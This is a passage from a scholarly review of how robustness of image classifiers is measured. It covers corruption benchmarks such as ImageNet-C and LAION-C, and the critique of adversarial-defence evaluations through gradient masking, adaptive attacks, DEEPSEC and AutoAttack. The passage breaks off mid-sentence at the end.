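A paper that reported only severity 5 would show nearly twice the average gain and omit all six conditions, out of 75, in which TENT lowered accuracy. Those six were at severities 1 to 3, where the network was already doing well. The losses are small (1.14 points for the mildest change in brightness), and the study covers one network on small images, so the effects may differ in size on ImageNet-C.

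Adaptation papers typically test only at severity 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves that level out because the corruption often hides the object. It runs its detailed tests on two kinds of noise, chosen after a first round showed where accuracy dropped. *SwordBench* explains both choices, but it and a typical adaptation paper can both report results on ImageNet-C without testing any of the same conditions.

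*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) shows that full reporting is still feasible. It uses all 75 ImageNet-C conditions to relate a network's error to a measure of how far its internal signals drift. The correlation is 0.78, but it falls to 0.53 after subtracting the average for each severity level, because drift and error both grow with severity. To compute confidence intervals, the paper resamples whole corruption types with their five severities, because results for the same corruption at different severities are not independent.

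Other researchers have changed the test because it leaves out something they care about. *RDumb++* (2026) uses streams of a million images with continually changing corruptions, since some adaptation methods fail only after running for a long time. Sreeram and colleagues added time limits to ImageNet-C. The method that won most often without a limit lost in 211 of 240 timed tests.

### Training on look-alike corruptions

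In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how much classifiers gain from training on distortions that resemble the test corruptions. Many robustness methods rely on data augmentation, and their developers usually remove distortions that appear in the test. But overlaying a few shifted copies of a picture produces something very like motion blur. In a small experiment, networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, although none had trained on motion blur itself.

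To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each distortion t by f(t), the average change it causes in a network's internal features. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption c is then the distance from c to the closest distortion that the scheme produces:

distance = minimum over sampled distortions a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

They use the closest distortion instead of the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. Across 512 training schemes on CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

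If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, matching ImageNet-C's average difficulty for an ordinarily trained network. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed, so they could not pick corruptions on which those methods failed. The table gives ResNet-50's average errors in percent, and each method's gain is the first row's error minus its own.

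| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
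| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain, but the losses were very uneven. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, and AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of a picture, are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions AugMix keeps about 60 percent of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 12 percent. (The last three rows are less exact, because those networks came from other groups with different training settings.)

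To check whether the new corruptions are simply harder, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as more data or a different architecture. Three did better on the new corruptions and two did slightly worse.

Results on their new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. If it had left out two of its ten, a checkerboard pattern and a kind of noise, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have had errors of 57.2 and 57.3 percent, against 57.4 for ordinary training. With only ten or 15 corruptions, one or two can decide whether a method seems to work. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a set of dissimilar corruptions that developers do not use for tuning.

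### Fifteen corruptions, fewer kinds of robustness

Similarity among the test corruptions causes a different problem, because it affects what the average rewards. Laugros and colleagues measure it with an *overlapping score*. They train one network on pictures with corruption 1, an identical one on pictures with corruption 2, and a standard one on clean pictures. Let G(i, j) be the gain in robustness to corruption j that comes from training on corruption i, where robustness is the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. Then

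overlap = max{ 0, ½ × [ G(1, 2)/G(2, 2) + G(2, 1)/G(1, 1) ] }

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the one being tested. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if training on one gives no gain on the other.

Of the 15 corruptions, the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlap most with the rest. A method that counters this kind of damage gets credit for it up to eight times. The next table compares mean Corruption Errors on these eight corruptions with those on the other seven.

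| ResNet-50 trained with | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 81 | 73 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 71 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

ANT, which trains a network on noise designed to confuse it, improves by 21 points on the eight corruptions and by 5 on the other seven. It beats AugMix on the full benchmark, but AugMix does better on those seven. The two would tie if the eight made up a third of the average instead of 53 percent, so the ranking depends on how much weight noise and blur get. Laugros and colleagues think that resistance to several blurs is worth no more than resistance to changes in brightness. That depends on how the model will be used, and someone who runs cheap cameras at night might disagree. The gains may also be uneven because an ordinary ResNet-50 does worse on the eight and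 so has more room to improve there.

The average also leaves out some corruptions. Laugros and colleagues found two that do not overlap with any of the 15: a plain border around the picture and a plain square over part of it. DeepAugment, the best of the four methods on ImageNet-C, did worse than ordinary training on both, by 7 and 9 points.

### How much of the range five levels cover

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced ImageNet-C's five uncalibrated levels with a continuous scale. They use an existing measure of image quality, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives. The degradation of a picture x to x′ is

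v = max(0, 1 − VIF(x, x′))

which runs from 0 for an untouched picture to 1 when no information is left. Robustness is the average accuracy over this whole range, or the area under the curve of accuracy against v.

Shen and colleagues divided the range into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it had at least 20 ImageNet-C pictures. Across the nine corruptions they checked, coverage runs from 33 percent (motion blur and frosted glass) to 59 percent (brightness). Gaussian noise has 44 percent coverage, with almost nothing below v = 0.5, so even its mildest level is fairly strong. This gap changes some comparisons. Under Gaussian noise, one network trained on stylized pictures is more accurate than a variant of it on ImageNet-C but less accurate over the full range.

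The study also tested 7,718 people recruited online, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on pictures with 14 types of corruption. None of the 21 networks matched average human accuracy across the whole range, but the best three beat people under very heavy Gaussian noise, above about v = 0.85. A benchmark that concentrates on strong noise can therefore make networks look closer to people than they are.

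The continuous scale removes the arbitrary levels, but evaluators must still choose how to weight the values of v. Equal weighting assumes that slight and severe degradation matter equally, and Shen and colleagues accept that other weightings may suit particular uses. The scale also cannot cover geometric changes such as elastic stretching, because VIF works only for changes to pixel values.

### From corruptions to new photographs

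Photographs can differ from the training data without being corrupted, and readers may take a good ImageNet-C score as evidence of general robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption with 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. One condition used ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.

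More accurate classifiers usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues first work out what to expect. They fit a trend β to 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the new test (acc₂) from accuracy on the standard one (acc₁). A classifier's *effective robustness* is the part that the trend doesn't explain:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Effective robustness (ρ) avoids the Relative mCE's assumption that every network should lose the same number of points. But a method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in acc₂ that the method causes. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5. Their accuracy on the frames was higher than their standard accuracy predicted, but lower than it would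 have been without that training.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. Several classifiers did far better than expected on corrupted pictures but no better than expected on the new photographs. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than others did, but training on them didn't improve those results. Much larger training sets helped most, but not reliably. In the best case, they cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

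However, DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which does very well on ImageNet-C, also had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the real change looks like the artificial one, which would explain why studies with different test sets disagree. ImageNet-C was not designed to predict results on clean new photographs, so the weak correlation is mainly a reason not to treat its score as a measure of general robustness.

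### Corruptions that the training data already contain

Researchers could keep the test corruptions out of the training data when they trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions are now familiar to these models, and that a high score may only reflect training on similar images.

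They offer three pieces of evidence. Searching LAION, a large public collection of web pictures, for the names of the corruptions easily turns up similar images. Models' scores level off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still differ widely on new distortions. LAION is also closer to ImageNet-C than to the new distortions, at about 40 compared with about 70 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections. This evidence is indirect, because none of the comparisons tests whether scores fall when corrupted pictures are removed from the training data. Schneider and colleagues' Instagram-trained networks gained nothing from adaptation, which fits the argument but could have other explanations.

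LAION-C, the proposed replacement, applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet pictures:

- a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- shifted strips and colours, as in a digital glitch
- bent vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other pictures
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

Each distortion has five levels, from almost no difficulty to a point where either people or a common network can only guess. The set has about 131,000 images, made from 273 pictures in each of 16 categories.

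Li and colleagues tested 58 models and found that accuracy fell much more steeply than on ImageNet-C. Low scores could also mean that the distortions destroy the object, so the team trained one large model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers and from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics, which shows that much of the information was still there. The new set is hard partly because the team dropped simpler distortions that current models handled well in early trials, whereas Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of their new set to that of ImageNet-C.

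Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with two and a half seconds per picture. The best models matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and lines (except at the strongest level of lines, where people did better) and were far ahead on the other three distortions. This comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition. Shen and colleagues' result is less favourable to networks, but they tested ordinary noise and blur and compared average people with single networks over the whole range, so both findings can be right.

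The human comparison also limits what we can conclude from the ageing argument. If web-trained models had only memorized common corruptions, they should have done badly on distortions they had almost certainly never seen, but they did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures.

### The case for keeping the old test

One response to an ageing benchmark is to replace it, perhaps continually. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, argue that repeatedly ranking methods on a fixed data set ends up selecting methods that fit that data set. They generate new test pictures for each model, altering every picture to mislead that model for as long as a group of large pretrained models still recognizes the object. They acknowledge that accuracies on different generated sets are not directly comparable,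 since one set may be harder than another. They divide each model's accuracy on its altered pictures by its accuracy on the originals, and rely on the pretrained models to keep the sets comparable.

ImageNet-C scores from different years can be compared directly because the test pictures are the same. Without adaptation, AlexNet from 2012 scores 100, ResNet-50 from 2015 scores 76.7, and a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 44.5 in 2020 (lower is better). A good score is still useful when a model has trained on similar corruptions, since a camera operator benefits from a model that reads blurred pictures well, however it learned to do so. But such a score no longer supports the claim that the model will cope with corruptions that weren't in its training data.

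A newer test can take over that second role if researchers report both tests for a while. Mintun et al. and Li et al. ran their models on ImageNet-C as well as on their own distortions, so readers can see how much of a change in score comes from the test and how much from the model. A reader who has only a 2019 ResNet-50 result on ImageNet-C and a 2026 result on LAION-C cannot separate these effects.

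## Image defences tested with attacks their authors chose

Unlike ImageNet-C, which uses the same pictures for every classifier, a test against attackers requires someone to search for the changes that fool each particular system. Until about 2020, the team that designed a defence usually ran this search itself, and a weak search made the defence look strong. In three re-examinations between 2017 and 2020, outsiders defeated or weakened 30 of the 32 published defences and detectors they tested, in several cases cutting accuracy from about 50 percent to almost zero.

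### How an attack searches

The usual attack starts from a test picture and changes it in small steps. It relies on a *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. At each step, the attacker works out the slope of the loss for every pixel (the gradient), shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the picture back if the change exceeds the perturbation budget:

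next picture = Proj( current picture + α × normalized gradient of the loss )

Here α is the step size and Proj does the pulling back. The tester chooses the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the starting points. A poor choice of any of them makes the reported robust accuracy too high.

One defence from 2019 combines several networks trained to disagree with each other. Its designers tried many attacks, but these were nearly identical and took only ten small steps. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tripled the step size in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 10 percent with 250 steps, then to 7 percent with three attempts per picture. A newer attack, not available to the designers, made the defence misclassify the remaining pictures.

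More attack steps also defeated adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. Its designers reported 27.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet under attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that accuracy fell sharply when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, and fell to 0.6 percent with up to 1,000 steps. The designers acknowledged the result but said that their own figures came from other networks. They had not released those networks, so nobody outside the team could check the original number.

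### Gradient masking

A defence can also spoil the gradient, so that the attacker's search fails even though the errors it is looking for remain. This is called *gradient masking*. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) already used the term for a family of defences, and showed that attackers could get around them by preparing images on a substitute network.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a margin m, where a positive margin means "cat". An attacker may darken a picture of a cat by an amount t between 0 and 1, and the margin is m = 4 − 10t. The classifier is wrong whenever t exceeds 0.4. A common loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and its slope at the untouched picture is

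10 / (1 + e^4) ≈ 0.18

so the attacker can tell that darkening helps. Now multiply every margin by 100. The new margin, 400 − 1000t, still turns negative at t = 0.4, so the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes. But the slope is now

1000 / (1 + e^400) ≈ 2 × 10^−171

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and returns the unchanged image, which the tester counts as a success for the defence. An attacker who tried t = 0.5, or divided the margin by 100 first, would find the error at once.

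Defensive distillation, an early defence, had much the same effect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the raw outputs of a network that reads handwritten digits and found that distillation raised their average size from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack on the distilled network succeeded on only 0.45 percent of the digits. After Carlini and Wagner scaled the outputs back down and made two other small changes, it succeeded on 96.4 percent. The modified attack succeeded on 86 percent of the digits against an ordinary network, so the defence offered no protection.

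The choice of loss alone can decide the result of such a test. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) ran two versions of one attack on a distilled network. The network kept 99 percent accuracy when the attack's loss used the final probabilities, but 0 percent when it used the raw outputs.

Designers can cause gradient masking without meaning to. In *adversarial training*, developers train a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a network trained this way on single-step attacks had learned to make its gradient misleading. It resisted the attack it was trained on but did worse against attacked pictures made using other networks.

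### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Some researchers tried to detect attacked pictures instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors and got past all of them. One detector caught 98.5 percent of the altered digits they had prepared against the unprotected network. When they attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger on average. They also warn that attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

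*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of the International Conference on Learning Representations. It excluded defences that came with mathematical proofs. All nine papers reported robustness to *white-box* attackers, who know the network and the defence completely. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking: they used steps with no usable gradient, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

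To get around this, they replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or averaged the gradient over many random choices. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The table covers five of the six that were completely broken. Budgets and data sets differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Gap in the original test | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy after re-test (%) |
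|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (colours recoded as ones and zeros) with adversarial training | Weak attack on the recoded values | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding the picture, for example from clean patches | No successful attack on the full defence | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Attack covered only a few random patterns | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (moves pictures towards more typical ones) | Designers considered an attack on the full defence impractical | 46 | 9 |
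| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Attack took a single step | not given | 0 |

The sixth was a statistical measure for detecting attacked pictures, which its designers had not intended as a defence. Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from an image generator, kept 55 percent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind it gives no protection, since the generator can produce pictures that fool the classifier. They attribute the remaining accuracy entirely to imperfect replacement.

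Adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent accuracy at the same budget, but adding thermometer encoding lowered this by 20 points. The designers had trained their network against the same weak attack they later used to test it, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with a different method. Their attack estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the input, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10 percent and that of a noise-removing defence from 75 percent to zero. The 2018 findings are hard to dismiss because two teams using different tools are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

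Only two of the nine defences kept the accuracy their designers had reported, and both were forms of adversarial training. One had 47 percent accuracy when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, a common limit, and the other had about 15 percent at half that limit.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that something is wrong with an attack:

- One step works better than many.
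- An attack without access to the network beats one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer paper's own results had shown the second sign. Adversarial images made using another network reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack, which was supposed to be stronger, reduced it only to 80 percent.

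Later designers began to report these checks. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) goes through all five and concludes that its method does not mask gradients. Accuracy fell from 76.81 percent under a one-step attack to 44.83 percent under a 40-step attack, as it should. But a stronger set of attacks reduced it to 39.43 percent, so the 40-step result had overestimated robustness by more than five points even though the method passed every check.

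### Averages over attacks

DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences (Ling et al., 2019), ranked defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects that security depends on the worst case, because no attacker picks a method at random.

Suppose classifier A labels 100 pictures correctly, and three attacks with the same budget reduce its accuracy to 80, 70 and 10 percent. The mean is 53.3 percent, but an attacker can use the third attack and reduce accuracy to 10 percent. Even that figure may be too high, because the other two attacks may break some of the ten pictures that withstand the third. If the first attack breaks four of them and the second breaks three more, only 3 percent of the pictures withstand all three attacks.

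Classifier B has 50 percent accuracy under each attack, with the same 50 pictures surviving every time.

| Way of combining three attacks | Classifier A (%) | Classifier B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | 53.3 | 50 |
| Lowest single result | 10 | 50 |
| Worst case for each picture | 3 | 50 |

A has a higher mean than B, although an attacker could fool A on almost every picture. Adding three more weak attacks that each leave A with 80 percent accuracy would raise its mean to 66.7 percent without any change to the classifier.

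To write the difference between the last two rows as formulas, let c(x, a) be 1 if the classifier still labels picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise:

lowest single result = minimum over a of [ average over x of c(x, a) ]

worst case for each picture = average over x of [ minimum over a of c(x, a) ]

The second figure can never exceed the first. For classifier A it could be from 0 to 10 percent, and a reader could not work out the exact value from the three published totals. A paper therefore has to record which pictures each attack succeeded on. Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often very close in practice, so most of the error comes from using the mean.

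DEEPSEC also prepared its attacks against an undefended network and replayed them on the defended ones, so it tested whether those attacks transferred, not whether the defences could withstand attacks made against them. It averaged results across different threat models, including attacks that a defence had never been meant to stop. Some perturbation budgets were large enough to turn any picture solid grey.

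DEEPSEC made a stronger attack look weaker by calculating success rates over different numbers of pictures. It reported a success rate of 39 percent for one attack and 16.3 percent for the stronger one against the same defence. It counted only pictures that had already fooled the undefended network, which were 134 out of 1,000 for the first attack and all 1,000 for the second. The first attack therefore fooled the defence with about 52 pictures and the second with about 163.

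Carlini also found errors in all five implementations he checked, four of attacks and one of a defence. When he ran the platform's version of one simple attack 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences in the published tables could be due to chance.

### The 2019 checklist

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected the mistakes from earlier evaluations into a checklist, which they planned to keep updating. Its most serious items ask designers to:

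- state a precise threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence works
- attack the complete defence with methods adapted to it
- release the code and the trained network
- report accuracy on clean pictures
- plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, far enough for attacks to succeed every time
- compare attacks picture by picture
- list every setting of every attack

Other items are quick tests of the attack itself. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack succeed on more images, the search had not finished. If a new attack fails, the designer should try it on a defence that others have already broken, because the attack may not work. An attack should break a defence that uses randomness when the tester holds the random choice fixed. If it doesn't, the attack probably has a fault.

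Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them mechanically. A worthless defence could meet them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not. They also ask for more independent re-testing, and estimate that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-examined old ones.

### Thirteen more defences

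By 2020, designers knew that they should attack their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost none of the defences examined in 2017 came with an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, and its attacks weakened every one.

The 13 defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. But they reported every defence they selected, so they did not leave out any that held up. The designers of 12 of the 13 confirmed the results. Three of the papers had no explicit adaptive test, and most of the others had one that was too weak. The table gives five examples.

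| Defence | What the original test lacked | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy after re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | An attack suited to a jagged loss | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Networks trained to disagree | Larger steps, more steps and repeats | 48 | 0 |
| Error-correcting codes | Any adaptive attack | 57 | 5 |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with random pictures) | Averaging over the blends at every step | 57 | 43.9 |
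| A classifier with one attack detector per class | Aiming only at the detector that matters | 30 | 11 |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps the k strongest signals and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the picture can switch which signals survive. The loss then looks like a series of flat steps with sudden drops, and the gradient at one point says little about what lies beyond the next edge. The designers relied heavily on pictures prepared on a separately trained network. The longer version of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50 percent accuracy. Its own attack averaged over 20,000 random changes at every step to smooth out the jumps.

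In other cases, the designers made the attack too complicated. One defence scored pictures with four terms, and its designers' attack tried to optimize everything at once. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one term had much influence. They attacked that term and imitated the scores of ordinary pictures to get past a detector, which reduced accuracy to 1 percent.

Some of the original papers contained clear signs that their attacks were faulty. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 percent when an attacker could shift each pixel by half the full colour range. A change that large can turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers of a detector for altered speech recordings found that their own attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change a recording, which is one of the 2018 signs of a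 faulty attack.

Some defences kept accuracy above zero under attack. Mixup inference kept 43.9 percent, but the adversarially trained network underneath it scored 42.5 percent without it, so the defence added little. Another defence, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, kept 15 percent.

### Why advice was not enough

Pintor and colleagues say that researchers mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines because the guidelines are hard to apply, and cite these 13 defences as evidence. At least one of the 13 dates from 2018, before the guidelines existed, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The more persuasive explanation is that most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks but used them badly, often copying an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to their own.

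Tramèr and colleagues explain that copying an existing attack cannot work, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Once an attack becomes a standard test, designers will find ways to pass it, deliberately or not. Advice to "use an adaptive attack" doesn't help much, since the difficult part is working out where a new defence is weak.

Careful designers' tests could also be flawed because of their software. Pintor and colleagues found that the standard attack in four widely used code libraries returned the last picture it tried, even if that picture failed and an earlier one had fooled the classifier, so users would have discarded successful attacks without noticing.

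They therefore turned part of the advice into six automatic checks for faults in an attack, such as missing gradients or an unfinished search. In tests on 100 pictures per defence, repairing the flagged faults reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from 77 to 1 percent and another's from 75 to 3 percent. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still left 9 percent accuracy and triggered two of the checks, so further work might have lowered accuracy more. They also caution that a defence may still be weak when no check is triggered.

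*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence whose designers had cited its clear, interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. The paper found only very slight robustness, and noted that an earlier defence also had clear gradients but weak protection.

### The defenders' side

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that every method fails, which testing a finite set of attacks can't do. Mathematical proofs avoid this problem but cover only the particular images tested. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), one leading type of proof usually guarantees protection only against changes so small that people would miss even larger ones.

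Thorough testing can also make a defence look worse than its rivals. One of the two defences that survived in 2018 had reached just 16 percent accuracy against the strong attack its designers used, in the same year that others reported 80 percent using weak attacks. A reviewer comparing the headline numbers would have preferred thermometer encoding.

A failed test doesn't prove that the underlying idea is worthless either. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they broke might help in another form. The 2024 re-evaluation adds that adversarial training came from careful work on ideas that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed.

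Tailored attacks take a lot of expert time. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Released code has since reduced the rebuilding work, and automation may reduce the rest. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences, and the better of two systems broke 21 percent of them. Models have improved considerably since then, so the expert time needed for tailored testing is probably falling.

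Results from tailored attacks are also hard to compare. If two teams each design an attack for their own defence, and one reports 50 percent accuracy and the other 45, the second team may only have attacked more skilfully. Croce and colleagues avoid such differences in skill by running the same standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. For almost every defence they re-tested, they measured a lower accuracy than the published one.

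## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed attack suite and a public leaderboard

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with the same settings on every image classifier. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences. AutoAttack corrected dozens of inflated results, but it badly overestimates the robustness of some defences, and many of RobustBench's rules are there to handle those defences.

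### Four attacks, one count

Croce and Hein trace many weak tests to the usual step-by-step attack's fixed step size and to a loss whose slope can vanish. Two of AutoAttack's components are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size as it runs. APGD starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

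The first version still uses the usual loss, called cross-entropy. The second uses the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which depends on the network's raw scores for the categories. If z_y is the score of the correct category, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other category) / (z₁ − z₃)

If the correct category scores 4 and the next two score 1 and 0, the DLR is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the DLR is −300/400, which is still −0.75, so the defence can no longer hide the gradient by scaling its scores. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong categories in turn.

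The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help.

The table shows how each component performed alone when Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published results. The last column gives each component's worst result, measured as the gap between a network's accuracy under that component and the same network's accuracy under the best component.

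| Component | What it contributes | Results lowered (of 49) | Worst failure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Automatic step size | 21 | 89 |
| APGD with DLR | A loss that rescaling can't flatten | 45 | under 12 |
| FAB | Search for the smallest change | 39 | 59 |
| Square Attack | No need for a gradient | 17 | 70 |

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. On k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with the jagged loss, the attacks left accuracies of 40.0, 32.3, 79.3 and 20.4 percent when run separately. Together they left 18.5 percent, because each attack missed some images that another broke. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

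Croce and Hein call AutoAttack "parameter-free", meaning that the user has nothing to set. They chose the settings once and kept them for every network and data set, so a designer can no longer stop the attack after ten small steps, on purpose or by mistake.

An expert who tunes an attack to one network can sometimes do better than the fixed suite. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of the ordinary attack on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the networks on which it did worse had gradient masking, and an extreme step size happened to work on them. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

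### Forty-nine published results

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's designers had published in 48 of the 49 cases. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Croce and Hein also re-tested nine results for randomised defences, averaging the gradient over 20 runs. All nine fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The corrections also changed which defences looked best. The table shows five defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, against attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

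| Defence | Published accuracy under attack (%) | With AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 36.5 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.6 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 29.4 |
| Standard adversarial training (2018) | 47.0 | 44.0 |

Standard adversarial training ranks last by the published figures but second by AutoAttack's. A researcher relying on the published figures would have had good reason to build on interpolation training, even though it was weaker than this older method.

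In the one exception, the designers had published 52.81 percent and AutoAttack gave 52.84. They had restarted their own attack 180 times, with 200 steps each, so a thorough test by a defence's own designers can match the standard one. Croce and Hein's counts cover only defences whose designers supplied a network or code, and several designers did not reply or had nothing to share.

### The rules of RobustBench

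RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget for each of its tables. For changes that limit each colour value separately, the budget is 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and 4 out of 255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues exclude three classes of model:

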